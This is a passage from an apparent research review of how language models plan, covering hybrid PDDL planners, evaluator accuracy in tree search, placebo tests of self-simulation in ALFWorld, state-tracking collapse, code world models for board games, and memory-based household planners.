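Hybrid systems can also depend on meaningful names. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot planner that combines Qwen3-32B with PDDL, solved 99.7% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 74.0% of the Mystery versions and 78.7% of those with randomised names. In the same comparison, direct planning solved none of the renamed problems. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares direct planning with a small Llama model trained to write PDDL for Fast Downward. Direct planning was competitive in one transport domain but much less stable overall, and it did especially badly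 on Mystery Blocksworld.

### When the model alone matches the planner

A planner is still useful when a model matches its total score, because planners and models fail on different tasks. A system that ran both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on each of the 360 tasks and kept any valid plan would solve at least 279, the sum of the higher score in each domain. It would solve more if, within a domain, each solved some tasks that the other missed.

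Running the planner first would also save a lot of computation. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners typically solve these tasks within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Classical planners also have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, which this comparison did not require.

The checker, VAL, is useful even without a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user could not reliably tell which plans would work just by reading them. VAL can identify the invalid plans with little computation, so the user can discard them, ask again or try a planner. It does not make the model more capable. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the comparison does not show how many failures a second attempt would have corrected.

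Kambhampati and colleagues accepted that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. They argued for using LLM-Modulo mainly on problems too varied for a planner's notation, such as a space mission whose plan several specialists must each approve. The 360 tasks do not test that argument, because all their rules and goals were already written in PDDL.

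## Experiments that vary the prediction or the evaluator

To find out why a planner with several parts beats a plain model, researchers usually remove one part and run the system again. Gu and colleagues did this with WebDreamer's imagined outcomes, and Rodionov compared agents with and without executable world models. The method works well for a part that only accepts or rejects, such as a plan checker, but much less well for a part that writes text for another part to read.

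WebDreamer generates a short passage about each candidate action. The passage predicts the next page, but it also lengthens the prompt, explains the action's purpose, and may repeat something the agent saw earlier. If the system does worse without the passages, any of these effects could be the reason. Chen and Chen therefore adapt the placebo from medicine, keeping a passage beside each candidate and changing only what it says. Researchers can similarly vary an evaluator by leaving it in place and setting how often it is right.

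### Setting the evaluator's accuracy

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, built evaluators whose accuracy they could control. Their results are now dated, because the proposer was CodeLlama-13B, a small open-weight model from 2023. Its tasks, which were not interactive, were to turn questions into SQL database queries and to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark by writing short Python programs.

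One study compared three ways of using an evaluator. In re-ranking, the model writes five complete answers and the evaluator picks one. In iterative correction, the model revises its best answer for up to ten rounds. In tree search, the model builds an answer one SQL clause or line of Python at a time, and the evaluator judges each partial answer by scoring the model's completions of it.

The artificial evaluator computed a score from the correct answer, then returned either that score, with a set probability, or one minus the score. When the probability was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 0.9, it improved sharply and began to outperform them. With a perfect evaluator, tree search correctly answered 76.2% of the questions in Spider, the easier of two sets of database questions, and re-ranking correctly answered 71.0%. On the harder set, Bird, the figures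 were 29.3% and 27.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking, mostly because of the number of completions it had to generate. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, tree search took 296 seconds per question, while re-ranking took 17.

This fits the earlier calculation about noisy evaluators. A tree search calls its evaluator far more often than re-ranking does, and one inflated score near the root can commit the search to a bad branch.

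Real models made poor evaluators. GPT-4-Turbo scored the right query above a wrong one about 76% of the time on both the Spider and Bird datasets, and CodeLlama-13B did so 58% of the time on Spider and 49% on Bird. In half of a sample of 50 mistakes by CodeLlama-13B, the query it scored higher did not run. Chen and colleagues therefore ran every query first and gave a score of zero to those that failed, which raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy to 79% on both datasets. When they also gave the evaluator each query's output, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90% on Spider and 89% on Bird.

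Tree search still gained almost nothing over re-ranking. With the improved GPT-3.5-Turbo as evaluator, tree search answered 66.0% of Spider questions and 22.7% of Bird questions, against 67.0% and 22.3% for re-ranking. Tree search had been the best method when the artificial evaluator was about as accurate as this one, although the two accuracies are measured slightly differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo's is the share of query pairs in which it chose correctly, while the artificial evaluator's is the chance that a single score is right. Chen and colleagues also examined 28 Spider questions that, with their strongest evaluator, re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17, the evaluator scored a wrong query higher, and in 11, the search stopped before it found the right one.

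The artificial evaluator also made random mistakes, whereas a model that overrates one wrong query will probably overrate similar ones. The 90% threshold comes from tests with one proposer, one search method and one kind of error, so a real evaluator may need to be more accurate than that.

### When a larger search does worse

A search can also waste a good evaluator. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, used Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that succeeded AlphaGo. Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on each task, proposed the steps. A second network, trained on the model's own right and wrong attempts, scored them. The researchers then increased the width, the depth and the number of simulations:

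| Task | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Standard | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | Standard | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24 | ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the standard search scored three points lower with the large budget than with the medium one, despite using more than twice as many tokens. On the problems it got wrong, it had repeatedly returned to a few actions and then favoured the most visited one, and a larger budget made this imbalance worse.

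ReSCALE modifies the search to divide the simulation budget at the root by a method called Sequential Halving. With eight candidate actions and 24 simulations, it tries each action once and drops the worst four, tries the remaining four twice each and drops the worse two, then tries the last two four times each and keeps the better one. Replacing this rule with the standard one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 points. Removing the random noise that varies which candidates are included lowered it by 1.7 points.

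Both searches used the same proposer and evaluator, so the evaluator's errors alone cannot explain the decline. ReSCALE's results are better evidence that the decline is avoidable than that more search keeps improving performance. From the medium to the large budget, ReSCALE gained only half a point on GSM8K, less than the spread in scores across its settings.

The study also isolates the effect of search fairly well. Using the same evaluator to pick the best of 32 complete attempts solved 54.1% of the Game of 24 problems with about 2,500 tokens, while both tree searches solved more than 83% with 2,000 to 4,000. On GSM8K, the tree searches' advantage was only a few points. A likely reason for the larger gain on Game of 24 is that one bad equation ruins an attempt, and a search that drops the attempt early can use its remaining tokens on others.

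### Predictions and placebos

Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from the text version of ALFWorld, where an agent finds, heats, cools, cleans and places household objects. Each decision had four candidate actions, one of which could not be carried out at that moment. The planner Fast Downward, given the location of every object, computed how many steps remained after each action. A choice was correct if it left the fewest steps to the goal, and random guessing would be correct about 26% of the time.

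The planner under test resembled WebDreamer. A model wrote a note about each candidate, then read the notes and rated the candidates from 1 to 9. Three open-weight models took part: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.8 27B with its long reasoning switched off, and Gemma 4 31B. The first row below gives accuracy without notes, and the others give the change in percentage points:

| Note beside each candidate | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
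|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of matching length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own predictions, swapped between candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result, with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True results, swapped between candidates | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
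| True result, with newly seen objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The results with false notes show that the models did not ignore what they read, which would have been the simplest explanation for the null result. The models followed the notes whether this helped or hurt, but their own predictions made no reliable difference.

Much of the explanation is executability, meaning whether an action can take effect at all. In one decision, the agent stood at a garbage can that held the CD it needed. Llama first rated taking the CD highest, at 7.34. It then predicted that going to the garbage can, where the agent already was, would reveal the CD. This prediction raised the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the highest-rated action. The true result, that nothing happens, lowered the move's rating to 5.04.

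Llama predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would succeed. Qwen and Gemma did so for only 25% and 27%, but their predictions added little because they mostly identified failures that the models' ratings had already identified. When Chen and Chen corrected only whether each prediction treated the action as executable, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama and by just over 2 for each of the others.

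Predictions from another model also helped when that model judged executability better. Qwen's notes raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not improve the accuracy of Gemma, which already judged executability about as well as Qwen. Llama's notes lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

No model could predict the contents of places it had not seen. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to visit or open somewhere new. Supplying the true result in these cases raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while supplying the models' own predictions changed it by −3.0 to +2.1 points.

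### From single decisions to whole episodes

Chen and Chen then ran the two larger models through 134 complete games of up to 40 steps. At each step the model proposed actions, and the planner rated the four most frequent ones:

| Method | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Rate the candidates without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Add the purpose of each action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
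| Add recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Add the model's own predictions | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Add true results | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Self-simulation had not improved single decisions, but it now helped both models as much as correct predictions did, even though the models' predictions about what they had not yet seen were usually wrong. When Qwen followed a prediction that the target was in a new place, the target was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits made without lookahead.

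The most revealing control replaces predictions with recalled observations. If a move leads to a place the agent has already visited, the note contains what the agent last saw there. Otherwise, it records that the agent has not been there. Qwen gained 6.0 points with these notes, compared with 9.0 from self-simulation. The share of moves that returned to a place already visited fell from 39% without notes to 32% with Qwen's own predictions and 29% with recalled observations. In one game, Qwen without notes searched shelves 1 to 12 in order, tried a few other places, and then searched the same twelve shelves again.

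Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation restates what the agent already knows just as it has to choose an action. Without a note predicting the result, the model must search a long history to work out what a short action such as "go to shelf 3" implies. The note states this before the model chooses. When they swapped Qwen's predictions between candidate actions, success fell to 76.1%, so the notes helped only when each described its own action.

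The evidence for this reading is strongest for Qwen. Gemma gained 6.0 points from its predictions but only 1.5 from recalled observations, which was not statistically significant. Its gain also only made up for a loss, because it had done worse when rating candidates without notes than when acting directly. Even for Qwen, the gap between predictions and recalled observations was four games out of 134 in a single run.

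"Restating" also covers both recalling an observation, such as that a shelf was empty, and making a rough prediction, such as expecting a watch in a drawer. Qwen's expectations were right twice as often as its ordinary first visits. The prompts included at most the last ten steps, so recalling an older observation would have given the model information that was no longer in its prompt. The single decisions came early, at a median of step 3, when there was little to recall, which may explain part of the contrast between the two experiments.

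Mistakes also do little harm in ALFWorld. An agent that opens the wrong drawer loses a step and learns what is inside, so a correct preview saves few steps over a whole game. If opening the wrong drawer ended the game, the advantage of true results over guesses should be much larger. Looking ahead several steps could also produce different results, because it can combine known facts to predict a consequence the agent has never observed, such as a second door staying locked because the key was used up on the first. A model with long reasoning switched on might already recall the facts on its own and gain less from notes. Chen and Chen tested none of these cases.

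### Which prediction errors matter

Better predictions also helped in other experiments when they contained something the agent needed. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Gemma 4 26B with no predictions, unreliable predictions and perfect predictions. The unreliable predictions lowered the share of actions that matched a teacher's, and the perfect ones raised it. Their system shows the agent a prediction only if the model assigned its words a high enough average probability. This filter would not remove a confident mistake, such as a fluent account of an impossible action succeeding.

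*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that a planner looking three steps ahead scored 7.5, whether it used a program a model had written or the true environment. A simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0. That score overstates the harm of bad predictions, because the planner treated any reply it could not parse as an action with no effect and looked ahead two steps instead of three. Neither problem affects the comparison between the program and the true environment.

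Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters which parts of the state a model predicts wrongly. They compared 55 world models in a grid world where the parts relevant to the task were known. Planning success correlated weakly with total prediction error (rank correlation −0.25) but strongly with error in the parts that affected decisions (−0.84). Two models whose total errors differed by 1% could have success rates of 97% and 37%. Changing the task could reverse the ranking of models.

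In ALFWorld, executability mattered in the same way as the missing key in the two-door program. Correct choices were strongly related to predicting executability correctly for every candidate, but had little or no relation to accuracy about newly revealed objects. An average accuracy score for a world model is therefore a poor guide to whether planning with it will work.

### A perfect simulator that agents may ignore

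In these planners, a program requests the predictions and compares the results. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, left that to the agent. They gave nine models that read both images and text an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a room, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The table shows success rates across all four, and how often each model used the copy when it was optional:

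| Model | No copy | Optional copy | Compulsory copy | Episodes in which it used the optional copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
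| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the optional copy, by one or two points on average. GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but it lost three points in navigation, which made up a large part of the test.

Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to how agents use foresight. They estimate that agents misused simulated outcomes at a rate of about 15%. Common faults included repeating actions and replanning without progress. Agents that consulted the copy more often also succeeded less often, although harder episodes would produce that pattern even if the copy did no harm. A separate test used questions about images and replaced the exact copy with a video generator. Five of the nine models used the generator for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never used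 it.

Some of the apparent harm has other causes. Each consultation of the copy used one of the 15 turns in an episode. When consulting was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 turns on it, which left about two for acting. GPT-5-mini's average episode length rose from 7.2 turns to 13.3, although Qian and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in length between the conditions. Agents also had instructions to treat the copy as "predictive, not authoritative", even though it was exact, so an agent that discounted its results was doing as it was told.

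Random variation was also large. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional copy in only one of 300 navigation episodes, yet with the copy available, 46 episodes changed from failure to success and 47 from success to failure. Almost none of those changes can be effects of simulation, so the paper's counts of episodes that the copy helped or hurt are unreliable.

Access to a perfect world model did not by itself make these agents good planners, because nothing made them compare several actions and take the best, as a search program does on every step. The result applies to simulation as an optional tool and provides little evidence about a search program that uses the same world model.

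### Losing track of the state

Even exact predictions are of little use if they start from the wrong state. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* measures how well agents keep a written record of the state as tasks grow. In its three artificial environments, agents move objects between containers, navigate rooms with keys and switches, or call software tools in the right order. The experimenters varied the number of things to track, called state size, and the number of conditions linking them, called state dependency.

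At each step, one model call chose an action from the record, and another updated the record after the result came back. A simulator kept the true state for comparison. The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, with state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40, four levels of dependency, and 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each combination. In the object-moving puzzle, the model succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or 40.

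A finer scan at the lowest level of dependency estimated where each model's success collapsed:

| Model | State size at collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |

According to the paper, stronger models reach the boundary later, but GPT-4o collapsed before the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These thresholds are for particular combinations of model and software, and none of the models tested is close to the best models of late 2026.

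A small rise in the error rate per step could also explain the sharp drop, and more simply than a limit on what a model can track. If 40 steps must all be correct, raising the error rate per step from 1% to 5% cuts the chance of success from 67% to 13%. The experimenters had also chosen the object-moving puzzle for their main tests partly because success fell steeply in a pilot.

The order in which the failures occurred is more useful evidence. Near the boundary, the record fell below 50% agreement with the true state before the first invalid action in 71–78% of the failed runs where both occurred. Both happened at the same step in 22–26% of these runs, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. When the record failed first, it typically did so two steps before the invalid action. In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5's record was 84% accurate three steps before the model's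 first invalid action and 39% accurate when the model took that action.

State errors therefore usually came before invalid actions, but this does not prove that they came before bad planning, because the measure does not count poor choices that are still valid. The experiment also did not correct the record to test whether the agent would recover.

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) made that kind of repair. Their agents shortened a list one item at a time, searched a tree for a value, or crossed a grid with holes. At every step, a program could give the agent the true state or the next simple subtask in an optimal plan. They mainly tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without long reasoning. The subtasks helped consistently, but how much the true state helped depended on the environment and the model. The comparison favours the subtasks, because each one leads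 directly to an optimal action, while an agent that knows the state still has to decide what to do. Still, the results show that correcting the state is not always enough.

Stronger models can also benefit from attending to the state. *SIMMER* (2026) examines hidden faults in plans. In one example, a plan uses a contaminated cutting board for vegetables, and nothing seems wrong until the dish is served. Asking frontier models to reason about the state before each action cut such faults by up to 72%. However, the prompt also made the models write more, which may explain some of the improvement. Placebo notes are meant to rule out this explanation.

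### Where the gains come from

The most dependable gains came from facts that the model choosing the action lacked or had not used. Running a query exposed errors that an evaluator had missed. Qwen's notes helped Llama but not Gemma. RAP's gain may have come partly from its list of legal moves, which showed which actions could be executed. Llama lacked this kind of information in ALFWorld.

Lookahead can also help by bringing old observations back to the model's attention. A program can often do this without any prediction, by looking up the last observation of a place. WebDreamer's results do not separate the benefit of recall from the benefit of prediction, because Gu and colleagues did not test notes that only recalled earlier pages.

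Search itself helps when it stops bad attempts early, as it did in the Game of 24 with the proposer and evaluator held fixed. That result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on a puzzle with no hidden state. To show the same for a current agent, an experiment would have to compare the agent with and without search, giving both versions the same facts, reminders and number of attempts.

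## Trials in board games and household simulations

Board games allow a fairly clean comparison between a model that plays directly and the same model with a search program, because both can work from the same written rules. This comparison is harder to make in household simulations, where the agent sees one place at a time, so its success depends partly on what it remembers.

### Playing from written rules

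In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in words and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and detects the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with the recorded games, and the model revised the code until every test passed or the model had used 500 calls. Monte Carlo tree search then ran 1,000 simulations in the finished program before each move.

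The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, with reasoning switched on and access to the same rules and records. Researchers at Google DeepMind used ten two-player games and invented four of them so that they could not have appeared in the model's training data.

Five of the games hide part of the state, such as the other player's cards. For these, the model also wrote an inference function, which guesses a hidden history consistent with everything the agent has seen. Each simulation starts from a new guess. If the agent holds the king from a three-card deck, the opponent holds the queen in some simulations and the jack in others. The search pools their results because the agent can't tell the two situations apart.

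Each pair of players met 100 times with the program moving first and 100 times with it moving second:

| Game | Hidden information | Result for the program with search | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | No | 200 wins | 200 |
| Connect Four | No | 200 wins | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | No | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
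| Generalized chess (new) | No | 200 wins | 189 |
| Bargaining | Yes | Average payoff 8.9, against 4.0 | 1 |
| Leduc poker | Yes | Average gain of 0.8 | 0 |
| Gin rummy | Yes | Average gain of 122 | 199 |
| Quadranto (new) | Yes | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of War (new) | Yes | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. But a player forfeits by attempting an illegal move or crashing, and the harness did not list the legal moves for either player. Nearly all the program's wins in backgammon, generalized chess and gin rummy came from forfeits. Those wins show that the program kept better track of the legal moves, but they provide little evidence about planning. Backgammon and generalized chess also have by far the longest lists of possible moves, with 1,352 and 5,555 entries compared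 with 7 in Connect Four. Listing the legal moves might have removed much of the program's advantage in those two games.

The better evidence for search comes from Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe, Quadranto and Bargaining, where Gemini rarely or never forfeited. The Leduc poker results varied too much to show a clear difference.

In gin rummy, the model's program still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls. It lost slightly on average to an opponent that moved at random, and it forfeited 94% of games against a search that used the exact rules. Its win over Gemini is misleading, because Gemini almost always forfeited first.

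In these trials, the model that wrote the program could see the hidden cards in the five recorded games. Lehrach and colleagues also tested a harder version, in which the records contained only what one player could see. In Bargaining, the inference function's guess fitted the observations in 67% of new situations, down from 100%, and the lead in average payoff shrank to 7.1 against 6.5. Results in Hand of War improved, with 95 wins and 67 losses. The researchers suggest this was because the model was free to choose a simpler description of the state.

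Another experiment kept the program but replaced the search with a small neural network, which trained in the program for 10 million steps and then chose moves without looking ahead. The network lost all 200 games of Connect Four and 196 of 200 games of backgammon against the search-based player. But it had trained only against a random opponent, so it may have been a weak example of play without search.

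Finally, the researchers compared searching in the model's program with searching in the exact rules. They describe the two as equally good in the fully observed games, but their detailed results for backgammon contradict this. The program won only 15 of 200 backgammon games, although it had predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly. The results do not show why, but the program may have made a rare error in a situation that matters.

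### Programs that pass their tests and still lose

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied errors of that kind. It first repeated the basic result with a small, cheap model, GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote a Connect Four program that passed every test on the first attempt. Search using that program beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. The direct player made no illegal moves, so its losses came from weaker play.

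The tests used a form of replay verification on games between random players. They were good enough for small games with complete rules. In tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable states found no error that could affect a search.

Aguilar Martín then added a rule to the Google DeepMind study's generalized chess game, in which players win by capturing the enemy general on a five-by-five board. Under the new rule, if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random players usually lose a general sooner, so the rule decides only 2.5% of their games, compared with about half the games between players that search. A program without the rule scores such endings as draws, so a search that uses the program gets no reward for protecting a lead in pieces.

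A program lacking the rule could score perfectly on the random-play tests, and it was right about at least 98% of the states its own search visited. It scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, counting a draw as half a win. A player with the full rules scored 49.5% against another player with the full rules. Each figure comes from 2,400 games.

That program was written by hand to isolate the effect of one rule. In a second test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from instructions that omitted the rule. Nine passed, all in runs where the sample games never triggered the rule, and those nine scored 34.5%. With complete instructions, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

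If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Let c be the drop in score when the program lacks the rule. The expected harm from relying on the tests is then:

expected harm = c × (1 − r)^N

If each random game has probability r = 0.0253 of revealing the rule, 40 games miss it 36% of the time and 200 games miss it 0.6% of the time. More games help here, but a planner can choose moves that lead to situations random play almost never reaches.

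An artificial game called Beacon is an extreme case. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. On each of eight turns, the player's type determines which of two moves is safe, and the other loses at once. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed. Two players who move at random both survive in about one game in 65,536. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that was correct until the final guess, when it reported the wrong type. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every one of 1,200 games. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the mistake.

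Detecting a missing rule did not lead to a repair. Two GPT-5.4 models wrote 120 programs from the incomplete chess instructions, with new sample games in each round of revision. None contained the missing rule, even though most runs must have included games decided by that rule. An audit then found that the error messages had never shown the model the correct results. After this was fixed, 12 more programs still lacked the rule, although the model had corrected nearly everything else in nine of them. When the instructions stated the rule, the model wrote it correctly.

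A few runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B and Claude Sonnet gave the same result. Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger models, or agents with more freedom to investigate, might infer the rule. Also, the chess rule was chosen because it rarely comes up in random play but matters in good play. None of the six other added rules tested in Connect Four and the chess game had both properties.

### Search within a single model call

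In all these trials, a separate program ran the search. An earlier paper, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), compared this with a search that the model writes out itself.

A transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, was trained on positions from chess, Connect Four and two other board games. Each move was scored by a specialised engine such as Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The model learned to write the next board, the legal moves and the chance of winning after each move, so it could propose moves, predict their results and evaluate positions in a Monte Carlo tree search. Even on randomly generated chess boards, it predicted the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

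More simulations made it a stronger chess player:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Search therefore added nearly 300 Elo points. A player with a 300-point lead can expect to score about 85% against the weaker player. The absolute ratings are less certain than the gain, because they depend on published ratings for fast games, which this model was too slow to play.

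For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on search trees written out as text. In a single call, the model listed several moves, wrote the resulting boards, considered the replies and chose a move. In one position it first preferred a queen move, but found the only winning move after writing out the next step for its top three candidates. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions and played better when asked for larger trees.

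A language model can therefore search internally if training has taught it to predict states accurately and to compare branches. The largest internal tree in the playing tests followed only four moves at each of two levels, though, whereas the external search ran up to 2,000 simulations. An external program also keeps exact visit counts and can use as much computation as its user allows, but the internal search needs only one call to the model.

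The result is now mainly of historical interest. The model could not hold a conversation, and its skill came from engines that had already scored millions of positions. A general model has to learn to search in other ways, and in 2025 its search was still unreliable. In the Google DeepMind trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason at length before each move, yet it lost every game of Connect Four to a simple search algorithm. Those trials included no model from late 2026, so they don't show whether general models still have this weakness.

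### Planning in a house the agent has only partly seen

In ALFWorld, an agent may need a mug without knowing where one is. If the PDDL problem doesn't specify the mug's location, a classical planner won't find a plan.

*MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses placeholders to plan with objects whose locations are unknown. Before every action, a program writes a new PDDL problem containing the facts observed so far and a placeholder for each object the agent still needs, with a list of places where that object might be. Fast Downward finds a plan, the agent carries out the first action, and the program replans using the new observation. A language model with 7 billion parameters translates observations into facts and planned actions into commands, but does no planning.

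Memory affects the plan in two ways. The program scores each possible place from 0 to 1 for relevance, by comparing a description of the missing object with what the agent has seen nearby. It then sets the cost of checking that place:

cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − relevance)

Checking a place has a cost of 1 if its relevance is 0.5 or more, and a cost of 4 if its relevance is 0.2. If the agent searches a place and finds nothing, the program excludes that place from later plans.

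The main test used 134 ALFWorld episodes with up to 150 actions each. LLM-DP, one of the systems compared, uses a language model to predict the missing facts before running a classical planner.

| Method | Success | Average actions | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.9 | 0.91 million |
| ReAct with GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 10.9 | 2.74 million |
| LLM-DP | 96% | 13.2 | 0.63 million |
| ReAct with GPT-4o | 83% | 38.2 | 5.07 million |

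MemPlan solved only two more episodes than GPT-5.1, so its advantage was shorter runs and fewer tokens. MemPlan also had the simulator's rules in PDDL. With a description of those rules in its prompt, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 86% without a planner.

The difference was larger in Robotouille, a cooking simulation. MemPlan completed 71.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.6% for ReAct with GPT-5.1. On tasks where some actions take time to have an effect, MemPlan completed 41.3% and ReAct completed 24.7%.

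To see which parts mattered, Song and Hoehndorf removed them one at a time on seven tasks from TextWorld, a set of text adventures, with three runs of each:

| Version | Score, out of 1 | Repeated checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.00 | 0 |
| Same cost for every place | 1.00 | 1 |
| No record of failed searches | 0.64 | 12 |
| No trained translation model | 0.36 | 4 |
| No placeholders | 0.27 | 0 |

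The relevance scores cut the average run from 38 actions to 31 but did not change the score. The record of failed searches mattered more. This agrees with the ALFWorld placebo study, in which recalled observations also reduced repeat visits. Six of the seven tasks came from families that the translation model had trained on, so the translation may be less reliable in unfamiliar settings.

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, an agent that carries its memory from one episode to the next. After each episode, the agent extracts short facts from the record and keeps those consistent with what happened. Its working state consists of these facts and its recent history. A language model uses both to propose actions, predict their results one step at a time and score the resulting states, as part of a search that looks ahead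 to a fixed depth.

Such facts can help an agent distinguish situations that look alike. For example, an agent that fails to open a second door with a used key could record that each key opens only one lock. In the next building, its lookahead would no longer predict that one key will open two doors.

Holt and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld and on text versions of a frozen-lake puzzle and a small survival game. It earned a higher total return than ReAct, search-only agents, and Reflexion, in which the agent writes itself advice after a failure. The comparison with search-only agents is the most useful because it suggests that lookahead works better when it draws on facts the agent has learned by acting. But the total covers repeated episodes, so an agent can fail early and still score well, which would not help someone who needs the first attempt to succeed.

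### Steering towards a planned condition

*Bayesian Language Decision* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents BLaDe, a system that plans without predicting what each action will do. Up to four times per episode, GPT-6 Sol describes a condition worth reaching, such as having a watch in hand. A faster decision model chooses the actions. It gives a probability for every option on a list without writing out any reasoning. Between plans, the system keeps the current observation, the last four actions with their results, and the target condition.

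For each action a, the decision model supplies three probabilities: h(a) given the observation and recent history, p(a) given the observation and the target, and o(a) given the observation alone. BLaDe picks the action with the highest value of:

h(a) × (p(a) / o(a))^w

The ratio measures how much the target raises or lowers the action's probability, and w sets how strongly the plan counts. Suppose history gives one action a probability of 0.6, but the target halves its probability from 0.4 to 0.2. With w = 2, its score is 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15. Another action has a probability of 0.2 from history, but the target triples its probability from 0.1 to 0.3, so it wins with a score of 0.2 × 3² = 1.8.

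The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which expresses the probability that an action will bring about the target in terms of the probability of that action given that the target comes about. The derivation assumes that once the agent has its current observation, recent history adds no information about an action's result. This is false in a house where the agent remembers what is inside a closed drawer, so Huang and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation.

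On 134 ALFWorld tasks with up to 50 actions each, success with w = 2 rose from 4.5% to 38.1% for the decision model Jev, from 35.1% to 70.1% for d3 and from 24.6% to 80.6% for Kev. The baseline was very weak, however, because it saw only the current observation and had no memory of what it had just done. A further comparison, with Jev and d3 on three sets of puzzle and grid games, separates the contributions:

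| What the decision model received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Current observation | 11.8% |
| Observation and last four actions | 27.7% |
| Observation, last four actions and target, in one prompt | 36.1% |
| The same information, combined by BLaDe's formula | 37.5% |

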